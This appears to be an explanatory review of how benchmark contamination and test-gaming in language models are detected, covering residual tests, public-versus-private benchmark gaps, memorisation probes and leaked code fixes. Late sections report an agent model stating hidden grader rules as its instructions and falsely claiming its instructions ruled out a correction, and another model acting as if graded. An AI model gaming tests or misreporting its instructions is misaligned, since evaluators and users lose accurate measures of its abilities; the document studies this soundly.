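An unusually large drop on a new version of a test does not necessarily mean that a model had been exposed to the old one. New versions often change the mix of skills tested as well as the difficulty, so a model may drop more than others because it is weaker at the skills the new version emphasizes. Six models scored 9 to 26 points lower on Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which has larger tasks and stricter grading than the previous version. A change in the skills tested is a much less plausible explanation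 for a drop on a close copy like GSM1k than on a redesigned benchmark.

### Rewording and overall performance

The mildest alteration is to reword the question. A model that has memorised the original wording might then fail, but models are also sensitive to wording on questions that are difficult for them, so sensitivity to rewording does not by itself show contamination.

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. They ran each question 24 different ways, by paraphrasing it, changing the worked examples in the prompt, adding noise or varying the randomness of the model's output. They counted a model as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times. Robustness rose with accuracy, which explained 92.4% of its variance.

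This is partly because a model that rarely makes mistakes has few chances to be inconsistent. But if a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get all 24 versions of a question right only 48% of the time. On IMDB, where the task is to decide whether a film review is positive or negative, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and gave consistent answers on 81% to 94% of the reviews. Their errors must therefore have been concentrated on a few difficult reviews, while most were easy for them however the researchers presented the task.

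Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that robustness comes mainly from competence at the particular task, and suggest that researchers can put less effort into measuring it separately. They also see little sign of contamination, because the models did not do consistently better on any one version of the questions.

However, the 92.4% covers easy and hard datasets together, and much of it probably reflects the contrast between them. Within a single dataset, accuracy is a much weaker guide to consistency. On IMDB, the models were within 2 points of each other in accuracy but 13 points apart in consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by 1 point in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller one on 56%. The study also covered only classification tasks and models with downloadable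 weights, so the pattern may not hold for coding agents.

Consistent answers don't prove that a score is uncontaminated either. IMDB and BoolQ are old public datasets, and a model that has seen a question in several forms could give the memorised answer to all of them. A model can also be consistently wrong and still count as robust on this measure.

The finding suggests that a search for gaming should compare models with similar scores. A model that scores 60% on a benchmark will probably be less consistent across rewordings than one that scores 95%, even if neither has seen the questions. A high-scoring model is more suspicious if it is much more sensitive to rewording than others with the same score. Even then, that difference can reach 22 points between closely related models, as it does for the two gpt-oss models, so an evaluator would need other evidence before blaming leakage.

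## Comparing a model with its peers on public and private tests

An evaluator who compares one model with many others doesn't need a private test that replicates the public one, or even matches its difficulty. The other models' results show which public score normally goes with a given private score. A model that does far better on the public benchmark than its private score predicts may have been specially prepared for it.

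A model's residual is the difference between its actual score and its predicted score, and the reference models are those used to make the prediction. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) presents a statistical test based on this comparison that doesn't require access to training data.

### Predicting a score from the reference models

Dekoninck and colleagues define contamination by its effect, counting a model as contaminated if, relative to other models, it does significantly better on a benchmark than on a similar one. This definition covers adaptive overfitting as well as leakage. A developer can hide memorised questions from a text search by training on paraphrases, but hiding this gap in performance is harder because the model's score on the comparison benchmark has to rise as well.

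The test starts with a suspect benchmark, a comparison benchmark, and the reference models' scores on both. Dekoninck and colleagues used 20 models from established developers and added an imaginary one that guesses at random. They sorted the scores on each benchmark separately and paired the lowest with the lowest, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. Then they fitted a smooth curve, H, through the pairs. The curve converts a score on the comparison benchmark into an expected score on the suspect one, so the excess is

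δ = S − H(S′)

where S is the model's score on the suspect benchmark and S′ its score on the comparison benchmark. In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the comparison benchmark, which the curve converts to 37%. Its actual score on the suspect benchmark is 72%, so the excess is 35 points.

The researchers used bootstrapping to test whether luck could explain an excess. This method repeatedly draws new sets of reference models and questions at random from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the excess each time. If the excess stays above zero in nearly all the draws, it probably does not depend on which models and questions the researchers happened to use.

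The meaning of an excess depends on the comparison benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo reword the original questions, which exposes a model that has memorised their wording. They also had it write about 1,000 new questions for each benchmark in the same style, which exposes a model that knows the old questions even when they are reworded. Finally, they used a different benchmark of the same skill, such as MathQA for GSM8K. This can expose practice with one benchmark's style, but it also picks up real differences in what the two benchmarks require.

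### What the test caught

To validate their method, Dekoninck and colleagues deliberately contaminated copies of two small models, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2. They trained each copy on half of a benchmark's questions and used the other half to measure how much its score had been inflated. This produced 61 usable models, 46 trained on the actual questions and the rest on paraphrases. The comparison with new questions detected 98.4% of the 61, and the comparison with reworded questions detected 89.1% of the 46. The best older method, which looks for signs of memorised text, detected 71% and 85% respectively, but only after it was tuned on questions known to be clean, which an outsider would not have.

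The estimated excess also tracked the true inflation closely (r² = 0.94). The only model that the comparison with new questions missed had a true inflation of only about 5 points. Among the copies trained on GSM8K that both comparisons detected, the excess was on average 2.28 times as large against new questions as against reworded ones. A model that has memorised a question can often answer a paraphrase of it, so a comparison with reworded questions alone underestimates the inflation.

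Every one of the 61 models was contaminated, so this experiment shows how often the test catches a contaminated model, but not how often it accuses a clean one. Results from the reference models are somewhat reassuring. Dekoninck and colleagues tested each of them against the others and found no significant excess over reworded questions on any of the four benchmarks they studied. Against new questions, they found five:

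| Model | Benchmark | Score | Estimated excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | GSM8K | 39.0% | 8.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | ARC-Challenge | 69.0% | 7.6 |
| Llama 2 70B (instruction-tuned) | HellaSwag | 85.6% | 3.6 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | HellaSwag | 83.7% | 3.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | HellaSwag | 86.5% | 3.1 |

Meta had reported that Llama 2 was contaminated on HellaSwag. Among models outside the reference group, Yi-34B had an excess of around 6 points on both ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. The top three 7-billion-parameter models on the Open LLM Leaderboard had an excess of about 7 points on GSM8K. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that selection explains the excess in these three models. The leaderboard featured thousands of models, and many developers merged existing models and chose the settings that scored best.

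The GSM8K results partly match those from GSM1k, the human-written copy of that benchmark. Mistral's models did worse than expected in both studies. But Microsoft's Phi models, whose scores dropped on GSM1k, showed no significant excess on GSM8K relative to the new questions written by GPT-4 Turbo. The two methods can give different results for a model even when both use new questions for the same benchmark.

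Phi-2 had the largest excess, probably for an innocent reason. It scored 59% on GSM8K, 39 points more than predicted from its MathQA result. GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, whereas MathQA in this set-up required it to answer immediately with the letter of an option. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that Phi-2, a small model trained to reason, needed to write out its steps. When a model scores higher on one benchmark than its result on another predicts, the difference can reflect the answer format more than preparation for the test.

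The statistics make such cases look more certain than they are. Bootstrapping accounts for the choice of models and questions, but not for how much individual models normally vary around the curve. Because the researchers sorted the two sets of scores separately, even two unrelated benchmarks would produce a neat rising curve. This matters little for reworded questions, where models that weren't tuned to the original questions should stay close to the curve. But when the two benchmarks are different, a model can be far from the curve just because it is better at one of them.

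### Two thousand residuals

Suppose the standard error does include that scatter. The reference models predict that a model will score 70% on a public benchmark, it scores 82%, and the standard error of the prediction is 4 points. Then

z = (82 − 70) / 4 = 3

If residuals follow a normal distribution, a model with no special preparation would do this well about once in 740 cases. That is strong evidence of special preparation if the evaluator suspected this model on this benchmark before seeing the result.

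A large residual is much weaker evidence of gaming if the evaluator found it by searching. With 50 models and 40 benchmarks there are 2,000 residuals. About 1 in 740 would reach z = 3 by chance, so two or three would do so even if nobody had gamed anything. Publishing only the largest residual is much like a developer publishing only the best of several scores.

Dekoninck and colleagues addressed this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which they used to limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results to 5%. The evaluator calculates a p-value for each residual, the probability of a residual at least that large without gaming, and ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. The limit for the *k*-th smallest is 0.05 × *k* / *m*, where *m* is the number of tests. The evaluator finds the last p-value below its limit and flags that result and all those ranked before it.

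With 2,000 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.000025, or a z of about 4.1. For the tenth smallest, the limit is a z of about 3.5. A residual of z = 3 would count only if at least 54 of the 2,000 were that large, because the expected number of false alarms at that level is 2.7, which is 5% of 54.

The procedure corrects for the number of tests, but it can't distinguish gaming from real strengths. Claude models would have positive residuals on agentic benchmarks and negative ones on video questions because Anthropic concentrated on agentic tasks. Real strengths like these also produce more large residuals than would be expected under a normal distribution.

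An evaluator can avoid much of the multiple-testing problem by choosing a single pattern to test in advance. Suppose 20 of the 40 benchmarks are public and 20 are private, and one model's residuals average +2 points on the public ones and −2 on the private ones. Each residual has a standard error of 4 points, so a typical one would not look suspicious by itself. But if the residuals are independent, the 4-point difference between the two averages has a standard error of 4 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or 1.3 points, and z is about 3.2. Since this is one test rather than 2,000, the result is much harder to attribute to chance. It could still reflect a difference between the skills that the public and private benchmarks measure.

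### When the reference models are gamed too

The residual test measures how unusual a model is compared with the reference models, so it works only if most of their scores are not inflated by gaming. Suppose every reference model had gained 8 points on the public benchmark from leaked questions. The prediction in the example would be 78% instead of 70%, and the model that scored 82% would have a z of 1 instead of 3. If only a quarter of the reference models had gained those 8 points, the prediction would rise by 2 points on average, and the wider spread of scores would raise the standard error to about 5.3 points. Together, these changes would reduce z to 1.9. A minority of gamed models can therefore be enough to keep the test from detecting another.

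Dekoninck and colleagues checked for this by predicting each reference model's score from the others' scores. They then removed Mistral 7B v0.1 but kept the two suspicious Llama models, to avoid flagging other models too readily. The check can find a few gamed models among ones that weren't gamed, but if gaming has raised all their scores by about the same amount, none will stand out.

They also argue that gamed reference models only make the test less likely to flag gaming. That is true if developers prepared those models for the suspect benchmark. If developers prepared them for the comparison benchmark instead, the curve would predict scores on the suspect benchmark that were too low, and a model that had not been gamed would appear to have been. A private comparison benchmark reduces this risk because developers have less opportunity to prepare models for it.

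Dekoninck and colleagues point out that relative results are enough for choosing between models. If all the candidates have gained equally, their ranking stays the same. But a buyer who wants to know whether any of them can do a certain job needs an absolute measure, which the residual test does not provide.

### Open-weight models on public and private benchmarks

The same comparison works for groups of models, where small differences can add up to a clear pattern. The best-studied groups are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and closed models, which are available only through the developer's service. Closed models have generally been ahead. If both groups had prepared equally for public tests, that lead should be about the same on public and private tests.

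Håvard Tveit Ihle runs WeirdML, a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. In *How far behind are open models?* (2026), Ihle and a co-author measured how far open models trailed closed ones on 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public. They set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek R1 crossed in January 2025, a delay of 4.3 months.

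Most benchmarks lacked results for some important models, which could make a delay look too long or too short. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each crossing was plausibly the first, and the two researchers overruled it in some cases, always to include a result it had rejected. This left about 110 data points. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones.

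The two sets share no benchmarks, but both show the delay shrinking until around the release of DeepSeek R1 and growing since. Ihle and a co-author take this as a sign that public benchmarks still give real information about progress, even though they seem to understate the delay by almost half. They suggest that developers of open models either fail to remove all benchmark questions from their training data or train their models to do well on the tests.

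### Why estimates of the delay run from three months to ten

Other estimates of the delay are mostly shorter. From January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average delay of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. In October 2026, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the delay in cybersecurity at six to seven months, using a version of the index built from security tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on this version, between two closed models from the spring, GPT-5.4 (157) and GPT-5.5 (162). They caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

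The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own hacking tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in mid-2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier.

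The most recent estimate of how far open-weight models lag is also the shortest. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model on that index was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

| Estimate | Tests | Period | Delay (months) |
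|---|---|---|---|
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 |
| Epoch AI | General index | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| AISI | Its own cybersecurity tests | Mid-2026 | 4–7 |
| Barry | Cybersecurity index | October 2026 | 6–7 |
| Raschka | General index | December 2026 | 3 |

Part of the spread comes from how each researcher measures the delay. Suppose closed models score 30% in January, 40% in April and 50% in July, and in October an open model reaches 50% when no earlier one had reached 30%. Raschka would compare it with the July model and find a delay of three months. Ihle and the co-author would find an average delay of six months, because the new model is the first open one to pass all three thresholds, with delays of nine, six and three months. Neither figure is wrong, because Raschka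 measures how far behind the best open model is, while the threshold method measures how long each level of performance was available only from closed models.

Epoch AI's rule is lenient in a different way, because it treats an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the closed model is not significantly better. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, and Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Their confidence intervals overlap so much that Kimi may well count as having caught up. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the average delay rose from four months to six.

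A lag measured in months also depends on how fast the leading models are improving. On Epoch AI's index, open models were behind by 8 points on average, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. So an 8-point gap can convert to four, six or eight months, depending on the method.

The date matters because a model falls further behind every day until a better open one replaces it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. A month later it was 93 days behind with the same score. The other flagship models Raschka lists were 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B) to 175 days (Amazon Ergo) behind at release. The next release can easily change a single estimate by a month or two.

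The researchers in Ihle's study used the same counting rule for public and private benchmarks, so these differences in counting cannot explain the contrast between the two. That contrast is therefore better evidence of unequal preparation than any comparison between the studies. Epoch AI says that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise more aggressively for public ones, so its own figure of four months may be too low.

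### Other explanations for the public-private difference

Faulty hosting could make open models' delay on private benchmarks look longer than it is. The people who run WeirdML, METR's tests and FrontierMath keep their questions secret by sending them only to outside hosting companies that promise to keep no data. These companies sometimes run open models with subtle faults that lower their scores. This would affect open models mainly on private tests, so it could create a gap between their public and private results without any gaming.

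Ihle and the co-author mention this problem but do not estimate its size. AISI also used outside hosts but found a delay of only four to seven months, so outside hosting does not always produce a delay of eight months or more. Running the same open model on a public benchmark through both its developer and an outside host would measure the effect directly.

The public and private benchmarks may also measure different skills. The delay was longest on reasoning benchmarks, but all three of those were private, so we cannot tell from the data whether it was longer because the tests were private or because they tested reasoning. Both sets include mathematics, but the private mathematics tests are FrontierMath and its hardest tier, while the public ones include school problems and competition questions. An open model might do relatively well on the public tests just because they are easier. A stronger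 study would compare public and private halves of the same benchmark.

Self-reported scores could make the delay on public benchmarks look too short, because developers can choose settings that favour their models. About 70% of the GSM8K scores came from developers' own reports. On Humanity's Last Exam, a public test of expert knowledge, the researchers had to add five open models by hand from public or self-reported sources, and these five account for every threshold that an open model was first to cross. The best remedy would be to use only benchmarks on which a single independent organisation tested every model. The researchers list six: GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and a mock mathematics olympiad qualifier on the public side, and WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's tests on the private side. If the difference between public and private benchmarks persisted among these six, self-reporting could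 not be the cause.

Some of the private benchmarks have also had leaks or given developers access, which mostly favours closed models. OpenAI had access to many FrontierMath problems, and companies with closed models receive ARC-AGI questions through their own interfaces. If that access raised their scores, closed models crossed thresholds too early and the private delay is overestimated. Luck has a similar effect if a benchmark tests more closed models than open ones, because the first model past a threshold has often scored unusually well by chance, and closed models get more chances to do so.

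METR's tests, which Ihle and the co-author count as private, provide some contrary evidence. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a delay of only about 4.4 months, based on a trend fitted to METR's data. But Mozilla advocates open software, and METR has tested few recent open models. A reader of Ihle's study pointed out that the last Chinese open model METR had tested, Kimi K2 in November 2025, performed about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months older. The same data can support a short delay or a long one, depending on whether the analyst fits a trend or matches individual models.

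Most of these problems would exaggerate the difference between public and private benchmarks, so the true difference is probably smaller than the headline figures. It is unlikely to be zero, because leakage and targeted training would both produce a difference, and other studies have found both in individual models. Some of the difference may not come from gaming. Ihle and the co-author note that large companies with closed models probably have more varied data and more feedback from business customers, which would make their models better at unfamiliar tasks in general.

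They speculate that the delay is even longer on real work than on private benchmarks, because developers also train on the kinds of task that are easy to turn into tests. Epoch AI tried six models on 11 tasks from its own work. According to Mantell and Stewart, closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while open models struggled even with those. This supports the speculation only weakly, because each model had only one attempt per task.

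### Whether private benchmarks last longer

If secrecy keeps developers from preparing for a benchmark, private benchmarks should also stay useful for longer. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in 60 text-based benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models' scores are too close together to tell apart and are near the highest score anyone has reached. By their measure, 29 of the 60 showed high or very high saturation.

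The study found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks and concluded that hiding the test data does not by itself prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If about half of public benchmarks saturate and private ones saturate at half that rate, we would expect one of the four private benchmarks to be saturated, compared with two if the rates were equal. A sample of four is too small to distinguish these possibilities reliably, so the study neither supports nor refutes the idea that private benchmarks last longer.

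The measure itself also depends on a debatable choice. Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the first and fifth models by its standard error to get R, and define saturation as

exp(−R²)

which is 1 when the scores are identical and approaches 0 as they spread out. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, they replace the number of questions in the standard error with its square root. A benchmark of 400 questions therefore counts as if it had 20. If its best model scores 90% and the fifth 84%, R is 0.57 and saturation is 0.73, which they class as high. With the actual 400 questions, R would be 2.5 and saturation about 0.002, which they class as very low.

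They tested this choice and found that the order of the benchmarks stayed similar (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks kept the same saturation class. The comparison between kinds of benchmark is therefore fairly robust, but the claim that nearly half are saturated depends on the choice. In a joint analysis, a benchmark's age and the size of its test set were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The researchers attribute the effect of age to developers' long exposure to the same target, though they note that their data cannot establish the cause. Older benchmarks could also be saturated because models have learned the skills they test.

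Private benchmarks could saturate as quickly as public ones and still show the longer delay that Ihle found between closed and open models. Saturation depends on the gaps among the top five models, which may all be closed. Those five may be tied on a private benchmark while the best open model is far behind them.

Saturation makes gaming harder to detect, because a model near the top of the scale has little room for a positive residual. If the score predicted from the reference models is 70%, a gamed model can exceed it by up to 30 points. If the predicted score is 96%, the model can exceed it by at most 4 points, so with a standard error of 4 points, even a perfect score would give a z of 1.

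## Signs of memorised tests in a model's own output

A drop in scores like the one on MaxxBench's altered tasks cannot show by itself whether memorisation caused it, but a model's output can give more specific evidence. If a model reproduces a hundred-word test question that was not in its prompt, word for word and with the original typo, it has almost certainly seen that question in training. The evidence is weaker when the model is more likely to have written the same text without having seen it, so finishing a problem with a stock phrase such as "Find m+n" proves very little.

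### The order of the questions

The order of a benchmark's questions is usually arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file has no reason to prefer the published order to a shuffled one. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a test. They calculate how probable a model finds the whole benchmark in its published order, do the same for *m* shuffled copies, and count the number *b* of copies that the model finds more probable than the original. Then

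p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

If none of 99 shuffled copies ranks above the original, p is 0.01. A model that was not trained on the benchmark would produce a result that extreme only once in 100 tests. Much smaller values of p would require a huge number of shuffles, so the researchers also developed a faster version that divides the benchmark into 50 parts and checks whether the model tends to assign a higher probability to the published order within each part.

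To see how sensitive the test was, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets. The test detected every set that appeared at least ten times in the training data, and sometimes one that appeared only twice. They found little evidence of widespread contamination in four public models. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) used the same test on multilingual benchmarks and found signs of contamination from several of them in small models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families.

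The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the order of the questions is arbitrary. If a file keeps questions about the same passage together, a model might assign that order a higher probability without having trained on it. The test also misses a benchmark whose questions the developer shuffled before training, and it requires the model's probabilities, which many companies do not reveal. Even a clear positive result does not show which answers the model memorised or how many points they added to its score.

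### Finishing a question from its beginning

In a completion test, the evaluator gives the model the first part of a question and checks whether it writes the rest. The test requires only the model's text output. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) cites a result in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reproduced the remaining text exactly for 54.6% of them.

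Anand measured how often such tests give false alarms, using seven open-weight models and problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest. Given the first 80% of each 2026 problem, the models completed 6.2% of the problems exactly, although all seven were released before the contest. Often the missing part was just a stock request like "Find m+n". Given 60% or less, the models completed none exactly, so this kind of false alarm is unlikely to explain the Qwen2.5-Math result.

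Scoring rules that accept a close match are less reliable. Under one such rule, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct appeared to have memorised 31.5% of the MATH-500 problems with at most eight words missing, but only 5.5% of those with at least 25 missing. Anand therefore checked whether models from other families could finish the same problems, much as the residual test compares a model's score with its peers'. When Anand counted only the problems that the other families typically could not finish, this model's overall rate fell from 22.6% to 11.4%, and the rate for every model outside its family fell below 2%.

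A negative result is weak evidence that a model was not trained on the test. DeepSeek built one of the seven models by further training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that had finished more than half of MATH-500. The new model showed almost no recall. It may have lost the exact wording but kept the benefit of training on the problems, though Anand notes that the experiment does not prove this. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), training on altered copies of test questions can raise scores almost as much as training on unaltered ones, and later training can erase the probability signals that other detection methods use.

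*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a different method, called CoDeC. The evaluator adds extra examples to the prompt and measures how the model's confidence in its answer changes. Extra examples usually make a model more confident about unfamiliar questions, but can disrupt its recall of memorised ones. CoDeC's score is the share of questions on which confidence falls. Like Oren and colleagues' test, it requires access to the model's probabilities.

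### Writing out the rest of the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* checks whether a base model can reproduce test questions without being shown any part of them, whereas a completion test supplies part of each question. The paper's method is to show the model a few solved examples and one test question, then disable the settings that normally stop it after its answer. A base model will usually continue with more questions in the same format, and the paper checks whether these match other questions in the same test set.

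A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced its full text, its options or passage, and the official answer. Differences in capitals and spacing were ignored, but paraphrases did not count. For HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the model had to reproduce the full description and the official solution, so a different working program did not count.

After answering problem 66 of HumanEval, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order. It even preserved the misspelling "examble". On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, 14 of the next 15 questions it wrote in one run were complete matches. The researchers tested four base models on 20 benchmarks, and the share of questions that leaked varied enormously:

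| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview (Tencent) | MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

ERNIE's results are very hard to explain without test-set leakage. The GPQA result is especially striking because the benchmark's owners restrict access to its questions. The output does not show whether anyone at Baidu included the tests on purpose, since copies could have come in with other data.

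All four models reproduced 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, including the two that reproduced little else. The researchers do not treat these matches as leakage. WinoGrande consists of paired sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one sentence can often write the other.

### What the leaked questions were worth

To measure how much a score depends on leaked questions, the researchers calculate an "Anti-Hack" score by marking every leaked question wrong and keeping the total number of questions the same. This lowers ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks from 85.17 to 68.55 and moves it from first to last of the four models.

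This is a harsh rule, because a model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorised. The published figures allow a milder adjustment, which leaves the leaked questions out instead of marking them wrong:

| Model | Original average | Anti-Hack average | Leaked questions left out (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 | 84 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 | 80 |
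| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | 78 |

ERNIE now stays first, so its fall to last place comes entirely from counting the leaked questions as failures. This rule is so severe that MiMo's HumanEval score drops from 98.8% to 25.8%, even though MiMo solved about 98% of the problems that had not leaked. The rule also penalises the WinoGrande matches, which account for more than a third of the points DeepSeek and Hy3 lose.

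Comparing ERNIE's accuracy on leaked and other questions gives a better idea of what leakage was worth:

| Benchmark | Leaked questions solved | Other questions solved | Fall under Anti-Hack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 99% | 97% | 84 |
| GSM8K | 92% | 86% | 74 |
| GPQA-Main | 76% | 50% | 26 |

Without the leaked questions, ERNIE's score on GPQA was about the same as its rivals' scores on the whole test (48% to 51%). If the leaked questions were not unusually easy, leakage accounted for about 9 points of its 59% score. Leakage seems to have added much less on OpenBookQA, where ERNIE could answer nearly all the questions without it.

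These estimates are probably too low, because a question that ERNIE did not write out may still have been in its training data. The strict rule can also miss leakage, as it does on HumanEval+, which has the same questions as HumanEval but its own official solutions and more tests. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the questions but only 6.1% with the matching solutions, so the Anti-Hack score gives it nearly full credit on HumanEval+ and almost none on HumanEval. Despite the zeros for MATH-500, any of the models could have learned from paraphrases or worked solutions, which exact matching misses, as Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*.

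The two adjustments therefore err in opposite directions. Publishing all four models' results question by question would help. If ERNIE's lead were much larger on the questions it had written out than on the rest, question difficulty could not easily explain the difference.

### Rules from hidden tests

Most people use models that have been trained further after the base stage. These models usually stop after answering, so they are less likely to recite the test's next question. In agents, memorisation can instead show up as output that reflects details of the grader.

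Terminal-Bench gives agents command-line tasks and grades the results with tests that the agents cannot see. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* summarises a report for R40 Research by Schaeffer and Räuker (2026), who found that in 23.3% of its attempts, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules from these hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule.

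The replication in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* counted tasks instead, with one attempt at each. A language model judged whether the agent had stated a hidden rule that appeared in neither its instructions nor anything it had read during the task. The researchers first let the agents work normally, then prompted them to list the instructions they had received:

| Setting | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
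|---|---|---|
| Working on the task | 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%) | 1 of 63 (1.6%) |
| Listing its instructions | 34 of 66 tasks (51.5%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) |

The first difference would arise by chance about one time in 50, and the second is far too large to be due to chance. But not every match comes from memorisation, because a model that has to list instructions may invent some, and a sensible guess will sometimes match a hidden rule. For example, one task asks for a four-part harmonisation in the style of Bach without giving any vocal ranges, and K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the tests check. A model that knows music theory might come close to those ranges without having seen the tests.

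A stronger example is a calculation about radioactivity in food, in which K3.1 Pro left out an extra correction despite having a physical reason to include it. It wrote that its instructions ruled the correction out, but they contained no such rule, and the hidden test accepted the result. The edited tasks are even stronger evidence, because a sensible guess should change when the instructions change.

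K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026), so the difference between the two models probably arose in the later training. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) describes that training as substantially more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. If these included Terminal-Bench tasks or close copies, the model could have learned the rules from rewards alone, without reading the test files.

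Other signs suggest preparation for tests in general. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that the older K3 often referred to a "grader" on biology tasks, even when there was none. This suggests that the model learned to respond as if it were being graded, but it isn't evidence that the model memorised any particular test.

### Fixes that were already in the training data

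Outsiders can check bug-fixing benchmarks for leakage by looking at the public history of the code. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) relies on the fact that developers usually train models on recent copies of public code, which still contain many old fixes.

Their method first checks whether a model was trained on the project. The researchers show the model the beginning of a piece of code and check whether it can supply a particular word. The words come from code that recurs within the project, but they are rare in other projects and hard to guess from context. If a model that had never seen the project would still get 10% of these words right, it would average five correct answers in 50 attempts and get 12 or more only 0.3% of the time.

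In the second stage, the researchers look for the human fix in the version of the project from the model's training cutoff date. If the code has changed too much for a direct comparison, they substitute the later code and run the benchmark's tests. A task counts as contaminated if the project passes the first stage and the fix passes the second.

Wu and colleagues tested BenchChecker on three models with known training data. Given one contaminated and one clean task, it ranked them correctly about 90% of the time, while older methods based on probabilities did little better than guessing. On commercial models, the first stage flagged the projects for every model, so only the second stage, which does not query the model, separates contaminated tasks from clean ones. BenchChecker therefore measures whether these models could have memorised a fix more than whether they did.

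After Wu and colleagues removed the contaminated tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the top ten submissions' success rates on tasks that take a person one to four hours fell by 20% to 29% in relative terms. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed, for example, went from 19 of 42 (45%) to 9 of 25 (36%). With so few tasks, a difference of this size in one model could easily be luck. The ten results also aren't independent, since they cover almost the same tasks and seven of the submissions use Claude 4 models. On the medium tasks of Multi-SWE-bench, a similar benchmark, the average relative fall was about 40%.

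The effect on the whole of SWE-bench Verified has become smaller over time. These are the best submissions for five of the models that Wu and colleagues compared:

| Model | Release | All tasks | Clean tasks | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 22.4% | 12.9% | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 47.2% | 33.3% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 42.0% | 26.4% | 37.2% |
| Doubao-Seed | May 2025 | 78.8% | 74.7% | 5.2% |
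| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 10.3% |

The decline from about 40% to 5% is real but somewhat exaggerated, because Doubao-Seed had the smallest fall of any model and a relative measure makes the same absolute loss look larger for a weak model. GPT-4's odds of success fell by a factor of 1.95, GPT-5's by 1.4 and Doubao-Seed's by 1.3.

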